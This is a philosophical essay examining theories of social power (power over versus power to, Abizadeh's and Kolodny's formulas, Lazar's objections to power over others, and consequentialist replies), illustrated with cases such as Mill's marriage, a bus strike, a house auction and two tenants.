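Suppose that Mill, who deplored his legal power over his wife, never threatened her or acted against her interests. Bachrach and Baratz, and Lukes in 1974, could not say that he exercised power over her, and their accounts would identify no other power he had over her. Dahl and Lazar ask what he could do, so they can say that he had a great deal of power over her.

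Abizadeh says that power is at heart the capacity to obtain what one might want. This account covers Mill even though he did not want this power, because the welcome test depends on whether something would happen if he came to favour it, not on whether he is pleased to be in that position. If he had changed his mind and decided to take his wife's earnings, the law would have supported him.

A manager who dislikes having power over her staff can resign, but only Parliament could have taken away Mill's legal power over his wife. It would therefore be unfair to blame him just for having that power.

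Lukes uses Mill differently, drawing on his account of how Victorian women learned to see their subjection as natural and even to value it. This is close to what Lukes means by the third dimension of power. A wife who had learned this lesson might defer to her husband even if he deplored her deference. It is less clear who had the power to teach it to her, since no husband, priest or schoolmistress could have done it alone.

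### Agents and structures

One answer is that the social structure had this power. A social structure is, roughly, a network of roles, norms, incentives and widely shared beliefs that reliably affects people's lives. Lazar cites the philosopher Sally Haslanger for the view that people can be subject to the power of structures, and Abizadeh lists Clarissa Hayward among those who speak of structures as having power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michel Foucault's work offers support both for and against this view. He wrote that talk of mechanisms of power makes sense only if "certain persons exercise power over others". But he also described power as a multiplicity of force relations that form a chain or system, and on this account power helps to make people who they are.

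This way of talking has some merit. Suppose every employer in a town assumes that mothers will not work late, and so none of them promotes a mother. Nobody planned this, and no single employer could change it much. A woman in the town has about the same prospects as she would if one man had ordered all the firms to hold her back. Lazar grants that if we could trace such effects to one person's decision, we would say that person had power over those affected.

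Lazar reserves "power over" for relations between agents, who need not be human; he thinks some AI systems already exercise such power. He does not claim that it is a mistake to say structures have power over people, only that his usage is more useful. Other concepts can describe how structures affect people's prospects and opportunities, but he thinks no other concept describes the relation in which one agent has power over another. On his account, structures often determine who has power over whom. In the United States, for example, the laws, and the way police and courts enforce them, put white people in a position of power over Black people. Gilabert similarly says that a system of property rights does not itself have power over workers but gives employers power over them, because people who own only their ability to work have to work for a wage.

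Lukes offers what may be a better reason for the restriction. He says that a company that sells a dangerous drug exercises power over the public even if its managers do not know about the danger, because they could have found out. Cigarette companies did not exercise this sort of power before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. If he is right, only those who could have known better can exercise power, and a labour market cannot know anything. One can ask a manager to justify her power or give some of it up, but there is no one to ask about the town's assumptions about mothers. Lazar's usage is therefore convenient for anyone who wants to know when power needs a justification. It does not make the woman's situation any less unjust, and she may well care more about changing the assumptions than about what to call them.

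### Power in both directions

On Lazar's first definition, Alice has power over Bob if she can get him to do what he otherwise wouldn't. His closing definition ends with "but not vice versa", a condition the first lacks.

Suppose two business partners each have documents that could send the other to prison. By the first definition each has power over the other, and by the closing one neither does. The first is more plausible, because either partner would be greatly relieved to hear that the other's documents had burned, and that relief would be hard to explain if the other had no power to lose. Similarly, Bachrach and Baratz wrote in 1963 that Nikita Khrushchev exercised considerable power over Americans, and pointing out that the United States had missiles too would not have refuted them.

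Taken literally, the extra condition would also exclude many ordinary cases. An employee can do his manager real harm by walking out in the busiest week of the year, but she may still have power over him. Lazar could say that he only meant "not to the same extent". He probably has equality in mind, since he describes power over as one-way and hierarchical when he explains why it conflicts with people's standing as equals. If so, one-sidedness belongs in an account of what is wrong with some power over others. The two partners may have a different complaint, or none, but each is still in the other's power.

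### How much power

Lazar measures power over others by its degree, scope and concentration. Degree is how large and how robust A's effects on B can be, including the risks A can expose B to. Someone who decides whether B lives has a much higher degree of power than someone who decides which advertisements B sees. Scope is how much of B's life A can affect, and over what range of choices. Concentration depends on how many people A has power over.

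Bachrach and Baratz had used a similar list, taken from the political scientist Harold Lasswell and the philosopher Abraham Kaplan. A traffic policeman's power has a narrow scope, since it may cover people only as motorists. The chairman of the tax committee in the US House of Representatives also has power mainly over one subject, but that power is immense and affects a vast number of people.

The concentration of power can vary while everything else stays the same. Compare a town where a thousand landlords have one tenant each with a town where one landlord has a thousand tenants. Each tenant may have the same lease and face the same risk of eviction, but power is far more concentrated in the second town. In practice, the landlord there will probably also have more power over each tenant, because a tenant who quarrels with the only landlord has nowhere else to rent.

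Dahl doubted that anyone could combine these measures into a single figure in a satisfying way. He could, for example, get ten students to come to an examination on a Friday afternoon when they would rather have left town, while the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. Dahl thought one could not say who had more power without treating attending an examination and moving a car as comparable responses. One can still say that A has more power than B if A has more on one measure and they are equal on the others.

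A very low degree of power over each person can add up to a great deal if there are enough people. Lazar imagines an evenly divided electorate in which A can influence each voter by a fraction of a per cent. Suppose there are 10 million voters, with 5 million on each side, and A has a 0.4% chance of switching each voter on the side he opposes. The expected number of switches is:

5,000,000 × 0.004 = 20,000

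Each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so A's candidate wins by about 40,000 votes:

5,020,000 − 4,980,000 = 40,000

If the voters respond independently, the number who switch will almost certainly be within a few hundred of 20,000. The result is less predictable if they all see the same message, which might fail to persuade them.

Dahl's measure gives very different figures for a single voter and for the electorate. A's power over the vote of any one person on the other side is 0.004, because 249 out of every 250 of them vote as they would have anyway. Without A, the election would have been a tie. If a coin toss settles ties, A has raised his candidate's chance of winning from one half to nearly one, so his power over the electorate's choice is about 0.5. This is why Lazar says A can have very little power over any individual but significant power over all of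 them together.

A's power over the result also depends on how close the election is. If his opponents had started with 5.1 million votes to his side's 4.9 million, the same influence would have switched about 20,400 votes, and his candidate would still have lost by almost 160,000. In Morriss's terms, A would have had the same ability to persuade people but not the ableness to decide the election. When the election is close enough for A to decide it, a voter may be right that he had almost no effect on her vote, but she will still live under the government he chose.

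## Whether power over is only a kind of power to

Someone who can swing a close election has power over the electorate, but we can also describe him as having the power to make his candidate win and to put millions of people under the government he prefers. Similarly, Alice has the power to make Bob give up his firm's secrets, and a surgeon has the power to remove a kidney while her patient is unconscious. If we can restate every case of power over others like this, then perhaps power over is one kind of power to, as the ability to speak French is one kind of ability.

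Morriss, Allen and Lukes (in his later work) accept that power over is only a kind of power to. Pitkin and Wartenberg reject this because they see two concepts, and Pansardi rejects it for a different reason. Many writers since Weber hold the reverse, that all social power is power over others.

### Two concepts

Pitkin pointed out that a person can have the power to accomplish something alone, whereas nobody can have power over others without others. This is true, but it does not show that there are two concepts. Nobody can beat Boris at chess without Boris, but being able to beat him is still an ability like any other. It involves a second person only because beating someone at chess does.

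A better argument for two concepts relies on the asymmetry that Abizadeh finds in one of the two main traditions. If A has power over B only when B has no such power over A, we cannot tell whether A has power over B from what A can do alone. *Some reflections on the power to/power over debate* (2017) gives "Smith is taller than Jones" as an example of a relation. Being taller than Jones is not a kind of height, although we can work out who is taller from both men's heights. Power over might likewise not be a kind of ability, even if we could work out who has it from what each person can do. But this argument will only persuade people who define power over as asymmetric, and two business partners who could each send the other to prison do seem to have power over each other.

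Wartenberg disagrees with other feminist theorists about how the power to transform people relates to power over them. The psychiatrist Jean Baker Miller defined power as the capacity to produce a change, and the philosopher Virginia Held wrote of a mother's power to help a child grow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most theorists who think of power in this way offer it as an alternative to power over, which they associate with men and domination. Wartenberg replies that this "transformative" power is itself a type of power over, but differs from domination because those who exercise it aim to empower the people subject to it.

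He is probably right about many of the cases. A swimming teacher decides when a nervous child goes into the deep end, and a few months later the child can swim. The teacher had power over the child and used it to increase what the child could do. So we cannot sort people into those who have power to and those who have power over, since the teacher has both. This does not refute Wartenberg, because two different concepts can apply to the same thing, as when a tree is both old and tall.

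### One capacity among others

Morriss defines power as the capacity to effect outcomes, and what other people do is one sort of outcome. On this view, a policeman has power over drivers because he can make them turn left.

In 1974 Lukes argued against defining power as power to. He thought such a definition obscures conflict, and with it people's main reason for studying power. He could have kept this concern when he changed his mind, because power over can be one kind of power to and still be the kind most worth studying.

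The reduction also helps with some puzzling cases. The sociologist Dennis Wrong imagined a man with paranoid delusions who stays indoors because he fears his neighbours will attack him. The neighbours affect what he does, but Wrong denied that they have power over him. *Some reflections on the power to/power over debate* quotes the example to support the claim that B must be able to anticipate A's behaviour realistically. A reducer can explain the case more simply by saying that the neighbours are not able to bring anything about here, since the man will stay indoors whether they want him to stay in or come out.

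The silent godfather is a harder case for anyone who wants to reduce power over to power to. In Abizadeh's vocabulary, he does not effect the killings, because he takes no intentional action. If power to were only the capacity to effect outcomes, he would have a power over his men that was not a power to do anything. But Abizadeh also identifies a more general notion, the capacity to obtain what one might want, and the godfather has that. The reduction should therefore start from the general notion.

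Even so, treating power over as a kind of power to may achieve little. The reduction works because almost anything can count as an outcome, including that Bob is afraid of Alice or that he depends on her for his job. If every fact about another person is a possible outcome, it is hard to see how any power over others could fail to be a power to bring something about.

### Pansardi and Morriss

People usually distinguish the two expressions by saying that "power over" describes a relation between people, while "power to" describes a disposition of one person. In *Power to and power over*, Pansardi rejects this contrast. She argues that what people can do in a society depends on their relations with its other members, so "power to" describes social relations as well. She concludes that the two expressions refer to the same category of social facts and pick out different aspects of it.

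Dowding separates "outcome power" from "social power". Pansardi replies that since Dowding measures power by how a person would fare whatever other people preferred, having outcome power means being able to override their preferences, which is already social power. This is convincing for a councillor who wants to build a bypass, but less so for a man who wants to recite a poem silently to himself. He would succeed whatever other people preferred, but only because their preferences don't affect whether he can do it.

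Pansardi also doubts that "power to" can name resistance and "power over" domination. Allen's scheme comes close to this, since her concept of "power to" is meant partly to make sense of how oppressed people manage to resist, as *Reconceptualizing solidarity as power from below* explains. Pansardi observes that some resistance meets Allen's own definition of domination, because it constrains what other people can do and damages their interests. Tenants who withhold their rent, for example, do both to their landlord. Pansardi thinks the two expressions would refer to different things only if people used them merely as labels for legitimate and illegitimate power.

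Morriss replied that Pansardi was right about how much people depend on one another but wrong about what follows from it. He cited Adrian Mitchell's novel *Man Friday*, in which Friday goes home and tells the other islanders about England. England is much colder than the island, but people there can live indoors only if they can pay someone for it. The tribe's doctor asks whether the English are too foolish to build their own huts, and Friday explains that they do not own the land. The islanders, who have no private property in land, find this ridiculous. Morriss also thought Pansardi could have corrected an Irish property developer who argued that the state could not take his palatial house in part payment of his debts because he had built it himself.

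For Morriss, this dependence is a substantive fact about societies and not part of the concept of power. Comparing an islander with an English labourer supports him. The two may be equally good at building huts, but only the labourer needs a landowner's permission. The labourer lacks a power that the islander has, the power to live in a hut of his own. If "power" meant something different in a country with landlords, we could not say that the landlords had deprived the labourer of a power that the islander still has.

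Morriss also wanted a narrower account of power over. He contrasted highway robbery with buying a car. Someone who pays the asking price has the power to get the car, but it would be strange to say that she has the dealer in her power. A robber changes his victim's incentives, while the buyer only accepts an offer the dealer has already made. Morriss admitted that a keen haggler might be a little like the robber, though he assumed that professional dealers will not go below a certain price.

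A further problem arises if a buyer has £10,000 and two dealers, B and C, are each selling a car for that amount. She has the power to buy either car but not both, which is easy to describe in terms of power to. Morriss asked what her power over B would be in this case, given that she loses it as soon as she buys from C.

Pansardi answered that the relational interpretation best captures how people use the concept of power in social and political theory. She said she gave no precise definition of power over because she was comparing two groups of definitions, one based on ability and the other on relations, rather than defending one definition.

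*Some reflections on the power to/power over debate* calls the exchange inconclusive and proposes an intermediate position. Morriss seems to be right that the two expressions do not describe the same facts. The car buyer's power depends on the dealer, on contract law and on other people's willingness to accept money. Her power is therefore as social as any power could be, yet she does not have power over the dealer. Pansardi is right that political theorists seldom care about powers that have nothing to do with other people. This is a good reason for them to concentrate on social powers, but those include the buyer's power to get a car.

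### Resistance and the idea that all social power is power over

Dahl wrote that power is a relation among people. Foucault contrasted power with capacity and said that power brings into play relations between individuals or groups. *Is Power Noumenal in Nature?* quotes Forst's definition of power, which is roughly A's capacity to change what B thinks or does by motivating him. Forst calls this capacity a "power to", but it is a power to move other people, and using it means exercising power over them.

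These writers are making a claim about social power, so they can accept that a hermit has the power to lift a boulder. The claim is somewhat plausible, since most of what a prime minister or a bishop can achieve depends on getting other people to do things.

Abizadeh thinks the claim is false and tries to explain why so many people have believed it. He begins with an agent, V, who is able to bring about an outcome, O. V acts within a social structure, c, such as a country with certain laws and customs. Other people in that structure may help, and Abizadeh calls the helpers X. Still others, Y, may try to prevent the outcome. V's social power is then a capacity of the following kind:

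within c, V can bring about O, with the assistance of X, despite the resistance of Y

Either X or Y may be empty. V has power with others if she has helpers and no opponents, and power despite resistance if she has opponents and no helpers. The formula has no separate term for power over. If V has power over someone, that is because O is something that person does or undergoes.

Abizadeh argues that people have confused power over with power despite resistance. Many writers after Weber assumed, as his definition suggests, that social power always involves a capacity to overcome resistance. If I can overcome your resistance, it is natural to think that I have power over you. All social power then seems to be power over someone.

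People can have social power without being able to overcome resistance. Neighbours who build a bridge that everybody wants have social power, even though they might be unable to build it if anyone objected. Succeeding despite someone's resistance also doesn't always involve power over that person. A girl who learns to read although her father hides the books has succeeded despite his resistance, but she has no power over him, and he still decides where she lives and when she goes to bed.

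A person can also have power over someone without being able to overcome their resistance. A doctor has such power over a patient who believes whatever she tells him. Her power depends on his not resisting, because if he began to resist, she could do nothing except argue with him. A Weberian might say that resistance need not occur, and that it is enough if the powerful person would prevail if it did, but the doctor's power does not depend on her being able to prevail.

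The diagnosis fits Bachrach and Baratz, who spoke of power only where A and B were in conflict. It fits Dahl less well, because the drivers in his example don't oppose the policeman who tells them to turn. Dahl may have concentrated on power over others simply because he wanted to know who ruled American cities.

### Acting in concert

Abizadeh credits Hannah Arendt's work with highlighting a point Weber's followers had ignored, that people can assist as well as resist one another. Arendt defined power as "the human ability not just to act but to act in concert" and distinguished it sharply from strength, force, violence and authority. In her terms, police who clear a square with batons have used violence, and the power belonged to the crowd that had gathered there. The management theorist Mary Parker Follett had earlier distinguished power over from power with, which she saw as a collective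 ability that depends on reciprocity among a group's members. Allen more specifically defines power with as a group's ability to act together for an agreed end or series of ends.

Jürgen Habermas objected that Arendt's definition excludes every strategic use of power, in which one person imposes his will on another. The crowd may have come to the square because of what the president can do to them, and political theorists need a word for that kind of power.

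She also wrote that power springs up when people act together and vanishes when they disperse. In *Power, Arrest, Dispersal*, the political theorist Markell (2011) thinks she clearly put it this way to emphasize how far her use of the word was from more familiar ones. He considers the depressing thought that this kind of power appears only for a moment and then gives way to army officers and to politicians who want Wall Street's money, but he does not think readers should stop there.

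Taken literally, the remark conflicts with the idea that power is a capacity, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is unclear whether Arendt fully accepted that idea. It seems better to say that the crowd keeps some power after everyone has gone home, because the government still has reason to worry if a hundred thousand people could fill the square again the next day.

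Abizadeh treats power with as a capacity that people can exercise in three ways: joint intentional action, strategic coordination and non-strategic coordination. Suppose the buses stop because all the drivers at a depot stay at home on the same Monday. They may have agreed on Sunday to do it together. They may have made no agreement, but each stayed at home because she expected the others to. Or each may have been fed up with the job and given the others no thought.

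### A strike

Imagine that the depot has ten drivers and the company needs at least four to run a service. Eight go on strike for higher pay, and the other two keep working. A bakery gives the strikers free bread. A retired director, who lives abroad and no longer has any connection with the company, phones the strikers and urges them to give up. After a week the company raises everyone's pay and puts up fares to cover the cost.

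Nadia, one of the strikers, is V in Abizadeh's formula, and the pay rise is O. X consists of the other seven strikers and the bakery. Y consists of the company, the two working drivers and the retired director. The structure includes the laws on strikes. If the company could lawfully dismiss all the strikers on the first morning, Nadia might have no power to bring about a pay rise.

Nadia's own part in the strike made no difference. If she had gone to work, seven drivers would still have been out, and the company would have had only three. On the view that people exercise power only if the outcome would not have occurred without them, she exercised none, and neither did any other striker. Abizadeh uses a more generous test. An action contributes to an outcome if it is a necessary member of some set of actions that was sufficient for it, as long as nothing else brought the outcome about first.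 Here any seven of the eight strikers were enough to stop the buses. There are eight ways to choose seven people out of eight, and Nadia belongs to seven of these groups:

groups of seven that need Nadia / all groups of seven = 7/8

She was therefore a partial cause of the stoppage, and she had some power together with the others.

Nadia's power depended on the other drivers' willingness to strike. Ingham and Kolodny describe a boss who threatens to fire anyone who votes for a union. Every worker knows that she will lose her job if she votes for the union and the proposal fails, so nobody votes for it. Ingham and Kolodny accept that the workers as a group have the power to pass the proposal. But they deny that each worker has the power to pass it with the others, and think it would be a cruel joke for the boss to tell her she does. Similarly, Nadia would have had little power if her colleagues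 had been too frightened to join her, even though ten drivers acting together can always stop the buses.

The strikers used their power with one another to get power over the company, which did something it would not otherwise have done. Power with can also depend on power over. If the union can fine members who go to work, its power over them helps keep the strike together. Abizadeh concludes that power over and power with do not exclude each other and that each can be the basis of the other.

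Kolodny agrees with Abizadeh that not all social power is power to overcome resistance, but he objects that Abizadeh's formula makes all agential power social. If the formula requires neither helpers nor resisters, it covers a woman who can hum a tune in her own kitchen with nobody helping or resisting her. Abizadeh could reply that, unlike a castaway, she lives in a social structure and other people could prevent her from humming. But then everything that anyone in a society can do would be an exercise of social power, and the word "social" would exclude only castaways.

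Kolodny proposes a different formula, in which Y stands for the people affected, whom he calls patients:

V can bring about O, with the assistance of X, thereby affecting Y

This solves the problem only if X or Y must include somebody. Under that condition, humming in an empty house is not social power, but humming within earshot of a neighbour may be. The definition no longer includes resistance.

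The two formulas give the people in the strike different roles:

| | Abizadeh | Kolodny |
|---|---|---|
| The other seven strikers | Assist | Assist, and gain from the pay rise |
| The bakery | Assists | Assists |
| The company | Resists | Affected, because it has to pay more |
| The two working drivers | Resist | Affected, because they get the pay rise too |
| The passengers | No role | Affected, because fares go up |
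| The retired director | Resists | No role |

Kolodny's list is more useful for working out to whom the strikers owe a justification. The passengers neither helped nor resisted, but they have to pay for the result and could reasonably ask why. The retired director opposed the strike as hard as he could, but it required nothing of him except some telephone calls.

Abizadeh's formula, however, takes into account whether the drivers could have won against a manager's opposition, which a union would want to know. Suppose the manager had secretly favoured a pay rise all along, and the strike gave her an excuse to approve one. The drivers would have got the same result with the same help and the same effects on everyone else, but they might have lost to a manager who was determined to fight. Kolodny can still say that the drivers' power was fragile because it would not have survived her opposition,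 as long as he denies that this makes it any less social.

His amendment may also revive the idea that all social power is power over, if one defines power over widely enough. Lazar counts any significant effect on another person's interests. By that standard, the strikers had power over the passengers as well as the company, and anyone whose social power significantly affects somebody else has power over that person. On Dahl's definition, the strikers had power over the passengers only if the higher fares could get some of them to do something different, such as walk. How much social power is not power over others therefore depends partly on how one defines power over.

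### Why a reduction would not settle the moral question

Even if Morriss is right that power over others is just the power to bring about certain outcomes, it may still need its own ethics, as killing does. Killing is a way of causing something, but even a perfect definition of it in terms of causation would not settle when it is permissible. Conversely, if Pitkin and Wartenberg are right that power to and power over are two concepts, it does not follow that power over others needs a special justification, since many distinct concepts raise no moral questions.

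The choice of words could still have political effects. Lukes came to believe that how people think about power can help maintain or challenge existing power structures. If a company's managers describe all their power as the power to get things done, employees may be slower to ask who is in a position to do what to whom. But that would be a reason to talk explicitly about power over others, which people can do whether or not it is a kind of power to.

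A defender of the reduction could accept all this and ask where the moral difference comes from. Killing needs its own ethics because the victim loses his life, which is a much worse outcome than what happens to the egg. Perhaps power over others also needs its own ethics only because of its outcomes. "Power over" would then be a convenient heading for a number of dangerous kinds of power to, and there would be no objection to power over others beyond its outcomes.

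The defender could also point out that killing is an act, while people can have power over others without using it. The comparison with killing is therefore at most evidence that exercising power over people raises special moral questions, not that merely having it is wrong. Nearly everyone is able to kill, but few people object to their neighbours having this ability. Someone who objects to a manager's power to dismiss her staff, even if she never dismisses anyone, therefore needs a reason that does not apply equally to the neighbours. One possible reason is that a neighbour would go to prison for murder, while the manager may be legally free to dismiss whomever she likes.

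## Why good results do not by themselves justify power over others

A manager who may dismiss anyone she likes can still be a good manager. Suppose she dismisses only people who deserve it, and the firm and its staff both do well. If the only question about her power is what she does with it, the staff have nothing to complain about. Lazar thinks they may have a complaint anyway. His reasons amount to the following argument:

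1. We can assess power to with the concepts we use for other goods, by asking who has how much of it and whether they will do harm with it.
2. Power over is a relation between agents, and there are presumptive objections to it whatever the powerful agent uses it for.
3. Good ends can outweigh these objections but cannot remove them.
4. So power over needs a justification of its own kind, which good ends alone cannot supply.

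The objections to power over others appeal to individual freedom, equality between people, and collective self-determination, which is a group's control over the terms on which its members live together. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar 2022) does not conclude that such power is always wrong, and points out that it can protect the weak from the strong. Lazar argues against judging power only by whether it distributes benefits fairly or does more good than harm. People who judge it that way consider what a manager's power is for, but not how she uses it or whether she is the right person to have it.

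The second premise could be about having power or about exercising it. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar mostly objects to anyone exercising power at all, which would leave the wife in Mill's example with no objection to a husband who never used his power. In the 2022 paper, Lazar says that B is exposed to a risk as soon as A has power over her. To cover Mill's example, the premise must be about having power.

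The existence of an objection to power over others does not by itself show that good results cannot justify that power. Noisy building work also faces a presumptive objection, but a council can deal with it by weighing the noise against the value of the building. If Lazar is right, power over others is different because the objection is to the relation itself. A manager's staff are in the same relation to her whether she dismisses people wisely or foolishly, so better decisions cannot answer the objection. A right of appeal might answer it, because it changes the relation.

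### Bidding for a house

Competition for scarce things makes it hard to believe Lazar's claim that more power to do harmless things is an unalloyed good. Suppose Priya has £200,000, Tom has £180,000 and Wendy has £150,000, and each would spend all of it on the same house. At an ordinary auction, Priya wins and pays just over £180,000. If everyone's budget doubles, Priya still wins but pays just over £360,000. The seller gains, but no bidder is better placed to get the house. If only Wendy's budget doubles, she wins at just over £200,000, and Priya loses a house she would otherwise have bought.

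Buying a house is harmless in any ordinary sense. Lazar could say that outbidding Priya harms her, but then his claim would cover very little, because jobs, customers and university places are scarce too. One of his own examples has the same structure. He welcomes software that lets people without artistic skill make attractive pictures, but asks how skilled illustrators will earn a living.

Wendy has two powers here, the power to pay £300,000 and the power to get this house. All three bidders can have more of the first at once, but not of the second, because only one of them can get the house. The second power is therefore relational in the sense that it is comparative, as Hobbes in 1640 said all power was. But it isn't power over Priya in the sense that matters here. Wendy can't tell Priya what to do, and she would be just as happy if Priya found a nicer house next door. If Priya has a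 complaint, it is that Wendy had more money than she should have had, which is a complaint about fair shares.

So the first premise holds once we remove the word "unalloyed". More power to do harmless things is good if it does not come at anyone else's expense. If it does, we have to ask whether the resulting distribution of power is fair, which is a question for theories of distributive justice.

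Lazar's wide definition of power over makes it harder for him to say this, because it gives Wendy power over Priya at the auction. The objections in the second premise would then apply to most competition, and the first premise would cover much less than it seems to. It would be better to use Abizadeh's welcome test, which depends on whether Wendy could keep Priya out of a house if she wanted to. She perhaps could at one auction, but Priya can go to another.

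If Wendy had £50 million instead, she could outbid anyone for any house in the village, so if she disliked Priya, she could keep her from ever buying one. Priya could still complain that Wendy has more than her fair share, but she could also complain that it is up to Wendy whether Priya lives there. The second complaint probably doesn't begin at any exact sum. So someone who worries only about power over others still has a reason to care how money is distributed.

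### Equal shares of power

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought it was a mistake to treat power as a good to be shared out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the view she criticized in Susan Moller Okin's work, though Young did not discuss Okin explicitly. In 1989 Okin wrote that husbands and wives have unequal amounts of "critical social goods", including power, work, prestige and economic security.

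Young's main objection to the distributive model was that it treats power as something people possess in greater or lesser amounts, rather than as a relation. She also thought that the model covers pairs of individuals but leaves out the institutions around them, and that it describes a static pattern although power exists only in action. Finally, in her view, it encourages people to look for domination where a few hold most of the power. She believed that in countries like the United States, power is widely dispersed but domination is everywhere.

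The main complaint needs more argument, because legal rights are also relations between people, and a constitution can give everyone the same rights. When a legislature ends husbands' control over their wives' earnings, it is natural to say that husbands and wives have more equal power, and Okin would have been right to want this.

But some cases support Young. Suppose ten households live around a pond, and each has a legal right to evict the household on its left whenever it likes. Power is perfectly equal, since each household can evict one other and be evicted by one other. Any family could lose its home because a neighbour was in a bad mood, but someone who looked only at how much power each household had would find nothing wrong. Redistributing the eviction rights could not make power more equal, and the obvious remedy is to abolish them.

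This is good evidence that counting shares of power over others is not enough. It does not rule out a distributive approach, because a theorist could count shares of security instead. All ten households have equally little security, and all of them could have more. But the theorist would then be judging power over others by its effect on security, as a consequentialist would recommend.

The rest of Young's criticism is less useful to Lazar. He cannot accept that power exists only in action if his argument is to cover Mill. He also has to say that her main complaint, that power cannot be treated as a good to distribute, applies only to power over. If it applied to all power, the first premise would be false. And not all distributive theorists think only about pairs of individuals. John Rawls, the best known of them, held that the subject of justice is the basic structure of society, as Young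 (2006) notes in *Taking the Basic Structure Seriously*.

In *Five Faces of Oppression*, Young also says that decision-making procedures, the division of labour and culture do not easily fit the logic of distribution. Lazar's argument does not cover these, because they can hold people back, as the town's assumptions about working mothers do, even if nobody in particular has power over those people.

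### The consequentialist reply

A consequentialist, who judges actions and institutions by their results, could accept everything so far about bidding and eviction rights and still reject the second premise. On this view, power over others is bad only because people tend to abuse it, so we should limit it only when the expected harm is greater than the expected benefit.

This view can explain a good deal of what people dislike about power that nobody has abused yet. Suppose the manager is decent, and the chance that she will dismiss a particular employee unfairly is only 2% in any one year. If the years are independent, the chance that she will do it at some point in ten years is:

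1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

The employee faces nearly a one in five chance of unfair dismissal, so he has good reason to want a right of appeal now. His manager's power may also harm him even if she never dismisses him. He laughs at her jokes, doesn't report the faulty machine she told him to ignore, and puts off buying a flat. His flattery may also make her a worse judge of her staff.

A consequentialist can also object to Mill's power over his wife, even if he never abused it. The law that gave him this power also gave it to every violent husband in the country. The law was bad because of its effects on wives in general, and nobody could have written it to give the power only to husbands who would not abuse it.

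The philosopher Richard Arneson applies this way of thinking to government. In *Defending the purely instrumental account of democratic legitimacy*, Arneson (2003) argues that democracy is morally legitimate, when it is, because it produces better consequences for people over time than any feasible alternative. He accepts that a different system would be right if it produced better results. Arneson (2019) includes a section on "scenarios that morally require nondemocracy".

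The utilitarian R. M. Hare imagined a country where it could be right not to abolish slavery. *Slaves and Citizens* (1985) summarizes his example. In the country, called Juba, a benevolent elite runs slave plantations for the good of all and forbids cruel punishments. People on the neighbouring island of Camaica are free but poor, and regularly try to become slaves in Juba. Juba's slaves have no part in making the laws that define their rights, and no right of appeal against their owners. Hare thought real masters would be unlikely to treat slaves humanely and would gradually become morally corrupt. He therefore considered slavery wrong because in practice it generally increases misery, not because it violates fundamental human rights.

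Hare had an explanation for why most people will find this hard to accept. He distinguished the intuitions people rely on in daily life from the critical thinking that decides which intuitions they ought to have. In his view, it is useful for people to be horrified by all slavery, because anyone who looked for a benevolent form of it would almost certainly get it wrong. Their horror is therefore reliable in every society they are likely to meet, even though it misleads them about Juba.

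### Two tenants

To decide between Lazar and the consequentialist, we need to compare two people who fare equally well, only one of whom depends on another person's discretion. The Juba example doesn't provide this comparison, because its slaves are better off than the free people they are compared with.

Ruth and Paula rent identical flats at the same price for thirty years. Ruth's landlord can evict her only if a tribunal agrees that she has broken the lease. Paula's landlord can evict her at any time and for any reason, but he never does. Paula likes him, doesn't worry about the lease, and speaks to him as frankly as Ruth speaks to her own landlord. Does Paula have any reason to object that Ruth doesn't have?

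The consequentialist can say yes if there was ever a real chance that the landlord would evict Paula. If so, she was lucky, like a passenger whose drunk driver gets her home safely. The example separates the two views only if we add that the landlord would not have evicted her under any circumstances.

This addition also raises a difficulty for Lazar. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar 2024) defines liberty as protection from wrongful interference and from the risk of it. Lazar rejects the republican view that freedom also requires eliminating the possibility of interference. He writes in a footnote that power is necessarily in tension with liberty as he defines it, but that is true only if power always brings some risk. If Paula's risk is zero, she is as free as Ruth by his definition. Self-determination is barely relevant to a dispute between two people. Lazar must therefore rely on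 equality and say that the landlord stands above Paula however well he treats her, whereas a republican could still say that Paula is less free than Ruth.

Consequentialists have two replies. The first is to deny that Paula has any complaint and explain the contrary intuition as Hare would. Tenants in her legal position usually do run a risk, so we still feel uneasy when a philosopher says that she doesn't. This position is coherent and probably explains some of the unease. But Paula could ask why it should be up to her landlord whether she keeps her home. Her question doesn't rest on a mistake about the probabilities, and his kindness doesn't answer it.

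The other reply is that Paula doesn't fare as well as Ruth. According to the London Review of Books' review of his *Moral Thinking*, Hare thought that a libertarian and a socialist who disagree about taxes are both committed to finding out which system would best satisfy everyone's preferences. If Paula would prefer not to depend on her landlord's goodwill, that preference counts. But this reply doesn't help if she has no such preference, and some Victorian wives learned not to have one. A consequentialist could go further and say that being subject to someone's discretion makes a life worse even if the person doesn't mind. That seems to concede the second premise, since it makes power over others bad however well the landlord uses it.

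The two views can also recommend different policies. Imagine a city that can afford only one of two options. If it vets landlords very carefully, one tenant in a thousand will be unfairly evicted each year. If it gives tenants a right to a tribunal, two in a thousand will be, because tribunals make mistakes. If nothing else differs, someone who cares only about evictions and their effects should choose the vetting. Lazar has a reason to prefer the tribunal, though he could still think the extra evictions outweigh that reason.

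Tenants could reasonably disagree about this, and the second premise is plausible but not proven. It also doesn't need to be as general as Lazar makes it. He says that power over others is always presumptively objectionable, even when A has power over B only because B loves A and A doesn't love B back. He thinks the objection is easy to answer in this case, because whom A loves is entirely up to her. It seems more natural to say that there is no objection in the first place. The argument loses little if we allow such exceptions, since it still applies to landlords, managers and governments.

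### Outweighing an objection

Suppose a river is about to flood a town, and the mayor orders everyone out without consulting the council because there is no time. She has no legal authority to do this, but the evacuation saves hundreds of lives. Lazar would accept that the lives saved outweigh the objections to her power. He gives emergency powers as an example of unaccountable power that may be justified in this way, though he thinks such emergencies should be rare.

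Lazar adds that the mayor's good ends justify her power only if she could not have achieved something comparably valuable by less objectionable means. Even if they do justify it, he says, the objections leave "a moral residue". The mayor presumably owes the council an explanation, and she should give up her new powers when the water goes down.

A consequentialist can agree with all of this, because accepting an avoidable loss is wasteful and towns do better when mayors have to explain themselves. The mayor's duties afterwards are therefore weak evidence that an objection remains.

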